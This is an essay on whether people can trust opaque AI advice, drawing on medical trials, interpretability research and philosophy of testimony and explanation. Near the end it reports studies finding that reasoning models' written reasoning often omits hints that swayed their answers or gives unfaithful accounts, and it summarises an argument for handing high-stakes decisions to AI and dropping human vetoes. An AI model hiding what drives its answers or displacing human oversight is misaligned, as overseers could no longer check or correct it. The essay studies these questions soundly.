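Goldman's original theory does not require a person to have any grounds for thinking that the method they use is reliable. That theory is of little help to a hospital choosing between two neural networks, since it needs to know which one is reliable. Durán and Formanek therefore add that people can believe a result without following the computation, but must be able to give reasons for thinking the method reliable if somebody doubts it.

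Such reasons can come from four sources:

1. *Verification and validation.* Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly. Validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
2. *Robustness analysis.* Researchers build several different models and see whether they give the same result. In one comparison, two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although one represented individual people and the other represented populations linked by travel. They differed by 5 to 10 percent on how many people would be infected.
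3. *A history of successes and failures.* Modellers know from earlier projects which techniques have worked.
4. *Expert knowledge.* Specialists approve the assumptions and judge whether the results fall within a believable range.

Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a weaker source of reliability than verification and validation, because experts can be idiosyncratic. They accept that it must count for more in fields such as climate science, where data for validation are scarce. They also admit that they cannot measure how much reliability each source adds, or say where the chain of methods used to justify other methods ends.

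The unfinished chain is probably not a serious problem, since a thermometer has the same one and people still use it to check for fever. The lack of a measure matters more. The rescuers at the flooded mine needed to know whether the machine was right more than nine times in ten. To find out, they would have needed to compare its past verdicts with the places where miners were later found, because a list of favourable signs could not show how often it was right. Of the four sources, validation matters most when someone has to act on the advice.

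A record also supports only the claim that someone tested. A doctor who trusts the record of Raghunath and colleagues' network should believe that a flagged patient with a normal-looking ECG has roughly a one-in-five risk of dying within a year, but the record gives her no grounds for believing that the patient will die in that time.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply the theory to medicine. They argue, for example, that if a program for calculating chemotherapy doses has proved reliable, medical staff are justified in believing that its next dose is right, even if nobody can trace how the program calculated it.

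Durán and Jongsma doubt that hospitals can solve the problem by using a second program to explain the first. Suppose the second program draws a heat map over a photograph of a mole to show why the first diagnosed cancer. The doctor now has to trust the heat map, and she cannot trace how that was produced either. This is a good reason to test explanation programs as strictly as the systems they explain, but they can still be useful. Durán and Jongsma themselves include transparency among the signs that a system is reliable. At one point they call it necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that their theory, computational reliabilism, does not require it. Durán has since extended the theory to algorithms in general, and he contrasts it with approaches that look for justification inside the algorithm, in its variables and functions.

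Durán and Jongsma also think that a doctor is justified in believing a reliable result, but that its reliability alone does not justify acting on it. Suppose an algorithm detects that a premature baby has an increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. One doctor starts antibiotics immediately. Another waits for the first symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. They can agree about the risk and still disagree about what to do, because the algorithm estimates the risk of sepsis without weighing it against the harm antibiotics might do. A record of correct predictions cannot settle this disagreement, though a record of how babies fared under each policy would help a great deal.

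### Testing experts by what anyone can see

People who cannot judge a system's reasoning may still be able to judge its record. Goldman made this point about human experts in a 2001 paper, *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* A layperson usually cannot tell which of two rival experts has the better argument, but some claims that only an expert can assess today become claims that anyone can assess later. For example, a layperson cannot check an astronomer's calculation of when and where a solar eclipse will occur, but they can go outside on the day and look. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about air conditioners can tell whether theirs works after a repair. With enough cases like these, a layperson can find out that an expert knows a subject without learning it themselves.

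The best-known network that reads the retina passed a test of this kind. In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, Poplin and colleagues (2018) trained a network on photographs from 284,335 patients and tested it on two other groups. Given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, it correctly told which was which about 97 percent of the time. For a smoker and a nonsmoker, the figure was 71 percent. Its estimates of people's age were off by a little over three years on average.

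Predicting sex has little medical use, since a doctor can ask, but it is a clear case of Goldman's test. Ophthalmologists had no theoretical reason to believe the result, but anyone with access to the patients' records could count how often the network was right. Other researchers could also repeat the test. In 2021, Korot and colleagues reached 93 percent on the same measure with photographs from the UK Biobank, a large British health database, though their model was less accurate on photographs from a separate hospital.

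Warnings of death are harder to test this way because the outcome may not be known for a year, and once doctors act on a warning, the outcome no longer shows whether the warning was right. If a flagged patient receives extra care and lives, the warning may have been a false alarm, or it may have prompted the care that saved her life. To find out whether the warnings help, researchers need to compare patients whose doctors receive them with similar patients whose doctors do not.

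### A trial of warnings from electrocardiograms

Lin and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, a randomised trial in Taiwan with 39 doctors and 15,965 hospital patients. A network read the patients' ECGs and estimated their risk of death. Doctors in the intervention group received its report and a warning message about each high-risk patient. Doctors in the control group treated patients without these alerts.

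Within 90 days, 3.6 percent of patients in the intervention group had died, compared with 4.3 percent in the control group, or about seven fewer deaths per thousand patients. The hazard ratio, which compares the death rates in the two groups, was 0.83, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.70 to 0.99. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Most of the benefit appeared among patients with high-risk ECGs, for whom the ratio was 0.69. These patients also received more intensive care if their doctors got the alerts.

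Patients did better when their doctors had the alerts, which is much better evidence for following such warnings than a record of correct predictions. Lin and colleagues could not fully explain how the alerts reduced deaths, much as doctors cannot fully explain how lithium works.

But the overall result only just excludes no effect, and it comes from one country. The doctors also knew which of their patients had triggered an alert. The trial had no comparison group whose doctors received warnings chosen in a simpler way, for example by age and blood pressure. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from prompting busy doctors to look again at very sick people, and a simpler prompt might have achieved the same. The most striking secondary result, a fall in cardiac deaths among high-risk patients from 2.4 to 0.2 percent, rests on very few deaths and is probably an overestimate.

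The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a stronger kind of reliance in breast cancer screening. It randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to the usual method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to one in which a network first gave each mammogram a risk score. Two radiologists then read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read the rest. According to results published in 2025, the network method found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 for the usual method, and reduced radiologists' reading by 44 percent.

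The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in early 2026. The trial counted cancers diagnosed between screenings, since many of these are cancers that screening missed. There were 1.55 per thousand women with the network and 1.76 without it. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that the new method was not appreciably worse, and it did.

In MASAI, hospitals used a score that nobody could fully explain to decide how many radiologists would look at each image. At least one radiologist still looked at every image, and the network marked suspicious areas for them to examine. The trial is therefore good evidence for dividing the work between people and machines, but it does not show what would happen if a hospital acted on the score alone.

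### Why overriding the system usually costs accuracy

Doctors in both trials could disagree with the network. People who think a proven record is enough are wary of letting doctors overrule it, and a simple example shows why. Suppose a hospital tests a system and a doctor on the same 100 cases, each with a yes-or-no answer.

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right | 75 | 15 | 90 |
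| System wrong | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The system is right in 90 cases and the doctor in 80. They disagree in 20 cases, and the system is right in 15 of these and the doctor in five.

If the doctor always follows the system, she gets 90 cases right. Suppose she feels that this is too passive, and overrides it in a random half of the disagreements. On average she corrects 2.5 of its mistakes and replaces 7.5 of its correct answers with wrong ones. She ends up with 85 correct answers. More generally, if she overrides a random share *q* of the disagreements, she can expect

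90 − 10*q*

correct answers. Every additional override makes her results worse on average, until at *q* = 1 she is back to the 80 she would have got without the system.

Overriding the system improves the results only if the doctor is right in more than half of the cases in which she does it. If she chose at random which disagreements to override, she would be right in a quarter of them. She therefore has to recognise which disagreements she is right about, and her confidence helps only if it is higher in those cases. She may be able to do this if she knows something about the patient that the system was not given. If she overrode it in exactly the five cases in which she is right, the two together would get 95 right.

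The doctor's opinion still has some use in the other cases. When she and the system agree, they are right in 75 cases out of 80, or about 94 percent, but when they disagree, the system is right only 75 percent of the time. Her disagreement is a sign that the case is unusually uncertain, even if the system is still more likely to be right than she is.

How much this matters depends on what else she can do. Return to the flooded mine, where leaving both shafts open saves nine of the ten miners for certain, and suppose that the machine and the rescuers have the same records as the system and the doctor, whichever shaft the miners are in. If the rescuers always block the shaft that the machine names, they save nine miners on average, which is no better than ignoring it and leaving both open. If they block that shaft only when they agree with the machine, and otherwise leave both open, the average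 is

(75 × 10 + 5 × 0 + 20 × 9) / 100 = 9.3.

The rescuers never replace the machine's choice with their own, but they still do better than if they followed it every time. A doctor can often do something similar by ordering another test. "Always follow the system" is good advice for someone who must choose between two answers, but it can be bad advice when there is a safe third option.

### Whether machines face a double standard

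Many people who accept unexplained decisions from doctors are unwilling to accept them from machines. Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that this is a double standard. Nobody can inspect the brain processes that led a judge to a sentence, but people usually accept the reasons the judge gives afterwards. Zerilli and colleagues think the same kind of explanation should be enough for algorithms, and that demanding a complete account of a machine's inner workings is a mistake.

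London makes a similar argument about doctors. Patients often differ from the people in clinical trials, so doctors have to judge how age or other illnesses might change the effect of a treatment. They do this using associations they have built up over years and can't fully state. Equally qualified doctors might reach different conclusions from the same facts, and the reasons a doctor gives afterwards may not be what led to the decision. Researchers can at least run a network on thousands of old cases and measure its mistakes, which would be much harder to do with a doctor.

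In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argues that words such as "interpretable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. She also argues that people who ask for interpretability usually want it as a means to something else, such as protection from discrimination, and they can often get that in another way. For example, an auditor can check whether a hiring program treats women unfairly by comparing its decisions on similar men and women, without understanding how it reaches them.

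One objection is that people's reasoning is less opaque than this comparison suggests. If a doctor makes a mistake, colleagues can ask her to reconstruct her reasoning. They may discover that she misread a blood test or relied on a guideline that has since changed, and they can then correct both her decision and her future practice. Durán and Jongsma note that medicine expects doctors to explain their mistakes in this way. Nobody can question the ECG network about the patient it missed, so a stricter standard for the network may be fair. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue, against Zerilli and colleagues, that higher standards of transparency for algorithms are sometimes appropriate.

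Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, replies that both sides have chosen the wrong comparison. People expect an ordinary person to explain an important decision in terms that most others can follow, but they do not expect this of a specialist. A patient would need similar training to follow a specialist's reasoning fully. Ross draws on the philosopher John Hardwig, who argued in 1985 that it can be more rational for laypeople to defer to an expert than to rely on their own reasoning, even if they could not understand the expert's evidence. In her view, patients trust doctors because institutions examine them, license them and can take the licence away, and because independently trained experts usually reach the same conclusion. Similar institutions could certify a network, and engineers could build several networks with different designs and training data to see whether they agree.

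Where a decision could seriously affect people's welfare, Ross would allow an opaque system only if no transparent process could do the job equally well, and only if the benefits outweighed both the harm from failure and the harm from leaving the job undone. She admits that the institutions for certifying AI are young, whereas those for certifying doctors have had a long time to prove themselves. To make up for this, she suggests that people might measure a network's history in epochs, or passes through its training data. This seems to be a mistake, because repeated passes through the same data do not add to a network's record in actual use.

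Her main reply works well for patients who cannot follow either the cardiologist or the network, because they have to rely on other people's checks in both cases. It works less well for the people who carry out those checks. Senior cardiologists decide whether a junior one deserves her licence partly by questioning her about tracings, but the people who certify a network have to rely much more heavily on test results.

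People who trust the record can answer that test results are often the better check. Surgeons had every opportunity to question one another about removing so much tissue, but it took clinical trials to show that they were wrong. This answer is strong for mistakes that an entire profession shares, but weaker for a single slip, such as a misread blood test, which colleagues can catch the same afternoon and which barely affects anyone's average results. The objection is therefore a good reason for hospitals to demand more testing of a network than of a doctor, but it does not show that testing can never be enough. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

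### From patients to public decisions

Some people would apply similar reasoning to decisions about the future of humanity. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions. One compromise would be for AI systems to advise while humans keep a veto. The essay argues that if the systems make better decisions than people, the veto will usually do harm, because the systems will usually be right when the two disagree. Similarly, letting a beginner veto the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves would be unlikely to improve his play.

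Bentham's Bulldog does not want this to happen yet. People would first need strong evidence that the systems were not secretly pursuing goals of their own. The systems would also have to do well on lower-stakes decisions, such as running a company, and then make high-stakes decisions jointly with people for a period. Governments might require leading systems from several companies to agree on a plan, so that no single company could impose its values. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests a legal process that would let humans take back control.

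The chess comparison repeats the disagreement example with a much larger gap in skill. It is convincing for chess because anyone can judge Carlsen's strength from his results. But the decisions that concern Bentham's Bulldog most include how to use the resources of space and how much the suffering of wild animals matters. People cannot check answers to these questions against a later result, as they can with a predicted eclipse. By London's rule, a good record of running a company would qualify a system only to run companies.

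The essay partly recognises the difficulty, and suggests that professional philosophers could judge whether AI systems had become better at philosophy than the best humans. But Durán and Formanek consider expert opinion one of the weaker grounds for trust, and philosophers themselves disagree about many of these questions. The case for handing over such decisions therefore depends mostly on how wise and virtuous people expect future systems to be. The argument from a record works much better for public decisions with quick, measurable results, such as when to issue a flood warning or how many nurses a hospital will need next week.

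## The view that advice needs reasons people can assess

People who insist on reasons think that even an excellent record of accuracy does not make up for their absence. A woman whose housing benefit stops because of a computer's decision may learn that the system is right 97 times in 100, but she still does not know what counted against her, whether it was true, or what she could say in reply. The official who signed the letter may not know either.

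Supporters of this view make three arguments. The first is that mistakes are harder to catch if nobody can see the reasons for a verdict. The second is about the person who makes the decision, and the third is about the people it affects. Keeping the arguments separate helps because high accuracy does a lot to answer the first but very little to answer the third.

### When the doctor and the system disagree

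Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens (2020) imagine a doctor who is 80 percent confident that a patient has a certain skin disease. Given the same evidence, a neural network predicts a different disease with about the same confidence. The doctor has to decide whether to wake her superior. She doesn't know how to weigh the two confidence figures, because neural networks are often overconfident and her own figure is a feeling that nobody has compared with results.

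The review *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* points out that talking a case through with a colleague can expose errors and blind spots. She can't do that with the network, so she can keep her diagnosis or give it up, but she has no way to improve it.

Grote and Berens think it is reasonable for the clinician to defer to the network, especially if she is a novice, because the network has probably learned from many experts. But they also think she lacks proper grounds for deferring, since she cannot tell how well placed the network is to judge this patient. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, are therefore only partly fair when they count Grote and Berens among those who would have her defer.

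People who trust the record would tell her to look up who is usually right when she and the system disagree. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the system was right in 15 of the 20 disagreements. Suppose the doctor can now see its reasons. She overrides it in a share *a* of the five cases in which she is right, and in a share *b* of the 15 in which she is wrong. She can then expect

90 + 5*a* − 15*b*

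correct answers, compared with 90 if she always follows the system. If the reasons help her catch four of its five mistakes and mislead her into rejecting one of its 15 correct verdicts, she gets 93 right. But *a* has to be more than three times *b* before she gains anything. Reasons that only make her more willing to argue will lower her score.

Reasons can also show what a disagreement is about. Pozzi and colleagues describe an imaginary system that recommends a full dose of blood thinners for a 75-year-old who has a small clot in the lung, a history of bleeding in the gut and a fear of the drugs. The doctor would rather give no treatment and watch the patient closely, and clinical guidelines do not settle which is right. The system may have found a pattern in similar patients that the doctor missed. Or it may lack something the patient told her, or give less weight than she does to the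 harm of a serious bleed. She should respond differently in each case, so Pozzi and colleagues reject any general rule that doctors should always defer, always overrule the system or always ask another doctor. But without some access to the system's reasons, she will often be unable to tell why they disagree.

### What the pneumonia model had learned

A flaw in a system can do harm even if no doctor disagrees with the system. The standard example is the pneumonia study that London discusses. In the mid-1990s, the researchers wanted hospitals to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, where treatment is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer.

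Neural networks did best. On one set of records, a neural network scored 86 percent on the same kind of ranking test used for the ECG network, while logistic regression, an older method that adds up a weight for each risk factor, scored 77 percent. On a second set, the network led by only about two percentage points.

The researchers found the misleading pattern through one of the less accurate methods, which produced rules that people could read. Asthma patients looked safer because they had gone straight to intensive care. Nobody saw this pattern in the network itself, which was never used on patients. The researchers inferred that the network must have learned the same pattern because it had trained on the same kind of data.

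The researchers knew how to repair the network, for example by retraining it without the asthma patients. They rejected it because it might have learned other mistakes they had not found. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received prompt care that made them look low-risk, and the network would then advise sending them home. The project chose logistic regression for patients instead. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the weight it gave asthma and change it.

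Twenty years later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), returned to the second set of records, with 14,199 patients, of whom about 11 percent had died. They used a model that people can read but that follows the data more closely than logistic regression:

score = β₀ + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

β₀ is a baseline, and each *x* is a fact about the patient, such as age or temperature. Each *f*ᵢ is a curve learned from the data, which a doctor can view as a graph. The last sum covers ten pairs of facts that matter in combination, such as age and cancer. The probability of death is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), so a score of −2.2 means a risk of about 10 percent. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which would raise that risk to at least about 23 percent.

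On the ranking test this model scored 85.7 percent, compared with 84.3 for logistic regression and 84.9 for the better of two complex methods that people cannot read. It rated asthma as lowering risk, and a doctor could delete or redraw the graph that showed this. The graphs also showed lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. The researchers in the 1990s had not noticed either problem.

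A repaired model would probably score slightly worse on the old records, because the asthma patients in them did die less often. A hospital that compared models only by their accuracy on such records would therefore choose the dangerous, unrepaired one. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, adds that the unrepaired model is still good for a health insurer.

London's rule of approving each system for one task allows for this, but a regulator has to suspect a problem before testing for it. The readable rule about asthma is the best evidence I know for the argument about mistakes.

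Even a readable model can have too many graphs for anyone to study. Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using almost 4,000 facts about each patient and a model with more than 4,000 terms, each with its own graph. They suggest showing doctors the terms that matter most for the patient in front of them, but accept that six terms cannot fully describe the patient.

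### Rudin's case for models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks systems for important decisions should normally use models people can understand. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she denies that this usually means giving up accuracy. She finds that simple and complex methods often do about equally well when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as someone's age or number of arrests.

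Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its owner keeps the formula secret. Rudin compares it with this list of rules, which a computer found in data from Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
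3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The program that found the list looks for the one that minimises

(share of past cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

If λ is 0.01, for example, a further rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. Trying every possible list could take longer than the age of the universe, so the program has to find the best one without doing that. On the Florida data, it did so in under a minute, and the list was about as accurate as COMPAS.

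A short list also prevents data-entry mistakes. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, a form with 130 entries has about a 73 percent chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99^130). A judge who can read the rules can also see what they leave out. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to consider this themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know the score leaves it out.

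Her evidence is strong for problems like this one, though it may partly reflect how hard arrests are to predict. If little in the data predicts arrest, a short list will do as well as a long questionnaire. ECGs are a harder case, because networks read them as raw voltages. Nobody could write a rule about the slurred wave in lead aVL until someone discovered that it might matter. Rudin thinks designers can make image-reading systems interpretable in some ways without making them less accurate, and she had not yet found an important decision that required a black box. But she worked mainly on problems in which people had already identified the relevant facts.

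Rudin proposes a law against using a black box for certain important decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. A later survey, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), gives a stricter version in which whoever uses the black box would have to prove that no readable model is similarly accurate. Black boxes would then rarely be used for such decisions, according to the survey. That standard seems too strict, because it is very hard to prove that nobody could build such a model. Rudin's weaker proposal, that companies must report how well readable models do on the same task, would be easier to enforce and would give a hospital most of the information it needs.

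Rudin and London disagree less than their language suggests. London has no objection to a readable model that is as accurate as the alternative, and they disagree only about cases where the readable model would be wrong about more patients.

There is also some evidence that readable models do not automatically help people catch mistakes, so seeing the reasons does not guarantee a higher *a* in the earlier formula. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked were *worse* at noticing when it made a large mistake, possibly because they had too much information to take in.

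### Doing the right thing without knowing why

So far, reasons have mattered because they help people get more answers right. The philosopher Alison Hills thinks that reasons matter for moral questions even if the answer is certain to be right. In one of her examples, Eleanor enjoys eating meat but knows that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong.

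If the friend is right and Eleanor has good reason to trust her, Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong, but she does not understand why. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Moral Testimony* (2014) compares this to knowing a physics formula but not why it contains one constant rather than another. For Hills, understanding why something is wrong means being able to follow an explanation of it, give one and draw the right conclusion in similar cases.

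Hills gives two main reasons to want this. The first is practical. Eleanor won't know what to do if somebody offers her an oyster while her friend is away. The second concerns character. According to Hills, a good person does what is right for the reasons that make it right. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes her description of such a person as "her own moral compass", in contrast to someone who merely has access to one.

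Many machine verdicts raise the same problem because they contain a moral judgment. Suppose a hospital committee has one liver and two patients who need it. The system recommends the younger patient, the committee follows the recommendation, and this happens to be the right choice. But the members do not know whether the recommendation was based on how long each patient would live, how long they have waited or how many children they have. They therefore cannot explain the choice to the older patient, and they have learned nothing that would help them choose between two different patients next week.

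This objection applies more strongly to some advice than to others. Taking an astronomer's word for the time of an eclipse does not make anyone a worse person, and a doctor who accepts a network's estimate that a patient has a one-in-five risk of death is doing much the same thing. Hills's argument applies when the doctor also lets a system decide what to do about that risk.

Even then, it may not be a good reason to ignore reliable advice. *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a philosopher's blog post, accepts that understanding is valuable and that Eleanor cannot get it from testimony alone. But it argues that relying on testimony may be less than ideal without being bad, and that Eleanor would not understand more if she ignored her friend. This seems right to me when ignoring the advice would harm other people. If the committee would choose the wrong patient half the time on its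 own, patients have little reason to accept those mistakes so that it can practise.

A friend can also explain a conclusion. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes deferring to someone from cooperative testimony, which it argues can lead to moral understanding. Eleanor could, for example, ask her friend about oysters. A machine could offer this kind of testimony only if it can give reasons.

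In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Andrea Ferrario and colleagues argue that even a very accurate AI system is not an expert, because expertise also requires understanding and intellectual abilities that such systems lack. They therefore object to the reason some philosophers give for an obligation to rely on such a system, which is that it is an expert. They think a person who makes a system part of their own thinking can form a hybrid with it, and that the hybrid can be an expert.

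They may be right about the word "expert", but this settles little about when to follow advice. People should leave a building when the smoke alarm goes off, even though the alarm understands nothing. The argument matters more for deciding what can replace a human expert. If a hospital dismisses its cardiologists because a network predicts deaths better, it loses people who can notice that a question is badly posed, and the network's accuracy does not measure that loss.

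### What institutions owe the people they decide about

The older patient who did not get the liver has a different complaint from the committee's. She may not care whether its members understood their choice, but she does want to know why it went against her. Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people have a moral right to such explanations from institutions that hold power over them and that they cannot easily leave. (Some laws also give people rights to an explanation, but her claim does not depend on them.)

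She bases the right on what she calls informed self-advocacy, people's ability to look after their own interests within an institution. People need this ability before a decision, because someone who knows how an employer chooses whom to promote can plan for a promotion. They need it afterwards to find mistakes and hold somebody responsible. The woman who lost her housing benefit can show that she had no second income only if she knows that the decision depended on one.

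John Danaher extended the worry to government as a whole in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). "Algocracy" is his word for rule by algorithms. He starts from an argument for rule by experts that the philosopher David Estlund set out in order to reject:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, whatever procedure produced them.
2. Some people know better than others which decisions these are.
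3. If so, those people should have the authority to decide.

Estlund rejects the last step, because being right does not by itself give someone the right to rule others. Danaher points out that algorithms could take the experts' place in the argument. Citizens might then get better decisions from a process they could neither take part in nor understand. He considers whether people could resist such systems or adapt to them, for example through human review, and is pessimistic about both.

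The best answer to the comparison between wise AI systems and Magnus Carlsen is that his results are a very good reason to take his chess advice, but they do not entitle him to move another player's pieces.

Seth Lazar's version concerns everyday systems that influence what people can know, what they can have and which options are open to them. According to Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Lazar concludes that those who design and use such systems owe the public enough explanation for a reasonable person to work out whether they are governed legitimately.

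Abiri uses "legitimacy" in a sociological sense, to mean the widespread belief that those who hold power use it rightfully. He cites Tom Tyler's finding that people are more willing to accept decisions that go against them if the authorities give reasons they can follow. People might therefore resist even an accurate system. Abiri does not demand an explanation of every output. Where an explanation is impossible, an institution could publish what the system is meant to do and not do, send short letters with reasons when a decision has serious consequences, and give people a way to have that decision reviewed.

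But people may accept a decision because of something that doesn't justify it. A polite letter with a false reason could reassure the woman as much as an honest one, at least until she found out. On Vredenburgh's argument, giving her the false reason is wrong because it would lead her to contest the wrong thing.

Tshilidzi Marwala accepts in United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* (2026) that human institutions were opaque long before computers, but he thinks scale makes a difference. With enough persistence, a person can question a flawed human judgment and get it overturned. This is much harder when a system makes millions of decisions a day and nobody can say why it made any of them. Marwala concludes that even a statistically optimal decision can be unjust if nobody can explain it, contest it or answer for it.

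He probably overstates how much people need explanations in order to appeal. A claimant can ask for the information the system used and correct it. She can also ask what would have changed the decision. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that he would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt. The bank can test that statement by running the system again with the lower figure, even if nobody understands how the system works. Rudin considers such statements inadequate for important decisions, partly because they do not help people take account of facts outside the system. The applicant also learns from them what to change, but not whether the bank was right to consider it.

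### Explanations made up afterwards

All three arguments assume that institutions could provide real reasons if they tried. The main reply is that, for a network nobody can interpret, they would instead provide an explanation that a second program produces afterwards. That explanation may be false, and it may make people trust the system more.

Rudin also makes this criticism in arguing for readable models. She says that an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would *be* the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. This is a little too strong, because a summary can leave things out without saying anything false. But her examples show how misleading such explanations can be. Suppose a program predicts arrests from age and criminal record, which both correlate with race in the data. A second program, built to explain the first, might reproduce most of its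 predictions with a rule based on race. A defendant would then hear that the first program had judged him by his race, which it never used.

Heat maps have a different weakness, which is that they show which parts of an image a network used but not how it used them. Rudin shows two heat maps for the same photograph of a dog. One is supposed to explain why the photograph might show a Siberian husky and the other why it might show a flute, yet they look almost identical.

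Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made a similar point about medicine in 2021. If a heat map highlights part of a lung, a doctor may assume that the network responded to the shadow she would have looked for, although it may have responded to something else in the same area. They advised hospitals to rely on thorough testing rather than on such explanations. In the same year, Boris Babic and colleagues warned that these explanations give doctors only an imitation of understanding, and argued that regulators should rely on clinical trials.

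Both papers predate chatbots that can explain their advice in fluent prose. Researchers have since tested whether these explanations accurately describe what produced the advice.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran one such test in 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked models multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with a hint added, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. In the rest, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer with no mention of the hint that had probably changed it.

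Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the problem without planting hints. They asked models paired questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. Some models answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. This happened in 13 percent of pairs for GPT-4o mini and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

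The two results fit together, because they measure different failures. A model can be very consistent and still leave out an influence on its answer. Leaving out a hint is also not the same as inventing a reason, and an artificial quiz may say little about medical advice. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages may not hold for their successors. What the tests do establish is that a reader cannot take a fluent explanation as a record of what produced the answer. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, makes the general point that natural language can make an argument persuasive without making it valid. (Whether overseers can still catch bad behaviour by monitoring such text is a separate question.)

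### What remains if faithful reasons are unavailable

In another Anthropic study from 2025, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When asked how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, carry the one, then add the tens. But when the researchers traced the computation inside the network, they found that one part estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. The explanation was not a faithful account of that computation, but it was still a valid proof that the answer is 95.

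An explanation can therefore be sound without being faithful, and the three arguments differ in which of these they require. If a chatbot warns a doctor against a drug because the patient's kidneys are failing, she can check the kidney tests and the drug's safety information, then judge the advice whether or not that reason produced it. Sound reasons may be enough for a doctor trying to settle a single disagreement.

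A system's reasons are not enough to reveal a hidden flaw, because it can give good reasons for the cases it gets right without ever mentioning the pattern that will cause its errors. Hospitals could partly make up for this by routinely training a readable model on the same data and using it to look for problems in the data. In the pneumonia study, the readable rule about asthma came from a different model and did not explain the network, but it exposed a misleading pattern in the records that both had learned from. This check would still miss flaws that only the complex system can pick up. Rudin describes a network for chest X-rays that had learned to respond to the word "portable" on the image, which indicated the type of machine rather than the state of the lungs. A readable model limited to medical facts that people had named would not have included that word.

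Hills's argument does not require faithful reasons either, because she wants Eleanor to understand why eating meat is wrong, not how her friend reached that view. If a system cannot give even sound reasons, people can often make the moral part of the decision themselves. The committee could ask the system for each patient's chance of survival with and without the liver, and then decide how much waiting time should count. That would address most of Hills's concern while still using the better forecast.

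Unfaithful reasons do the most damage to the argument about the people affected. If the woman's benefit stopped because of her postcode, a sound argument about her income does not help her, even if it would have justified the same decision. Such an argument may also hide discrimination. An institution that cannot give her faithful reasons could at least offer her the information it used, the system's error rate for people in her situation, and a new decision by someone who has the power to reverse the first and must give their own reasons.

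That person may well be less accurate than the system, in which case some of the new decisions will be worse than the old ones. Accepting worse decisions seems justified when an authority takes away someone's income or liberty, because the two have opposing interests and the person affected has no other protection against abuse. It is much harder to justify for a mammogram, where the patient and the hospital both want the right answer and a worse one would harm her health.

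## The view that answers can be checked without following the reasoning

Claude's account of how it did the addition was false, but anyone could still use it to confirm the answer. People who hold the fourth view think that someone taking advice often needs only a way to check the system's answer, which the system should provide. They care less about how the system reached the answer or how often it has been right before. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2024 that AI assistance improves people's decisions only if it makes the recommendation easier to verify.

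### Why checking can be easier than finding

Suppose someone wants two whole numbers, both larger than 1, that multiply to 8,633. Working by hand, they could try dividing it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, and would succeed on the 24th attempt, with 89. Someone who is given the answer, 89 times 97, can check it with one multiplication.

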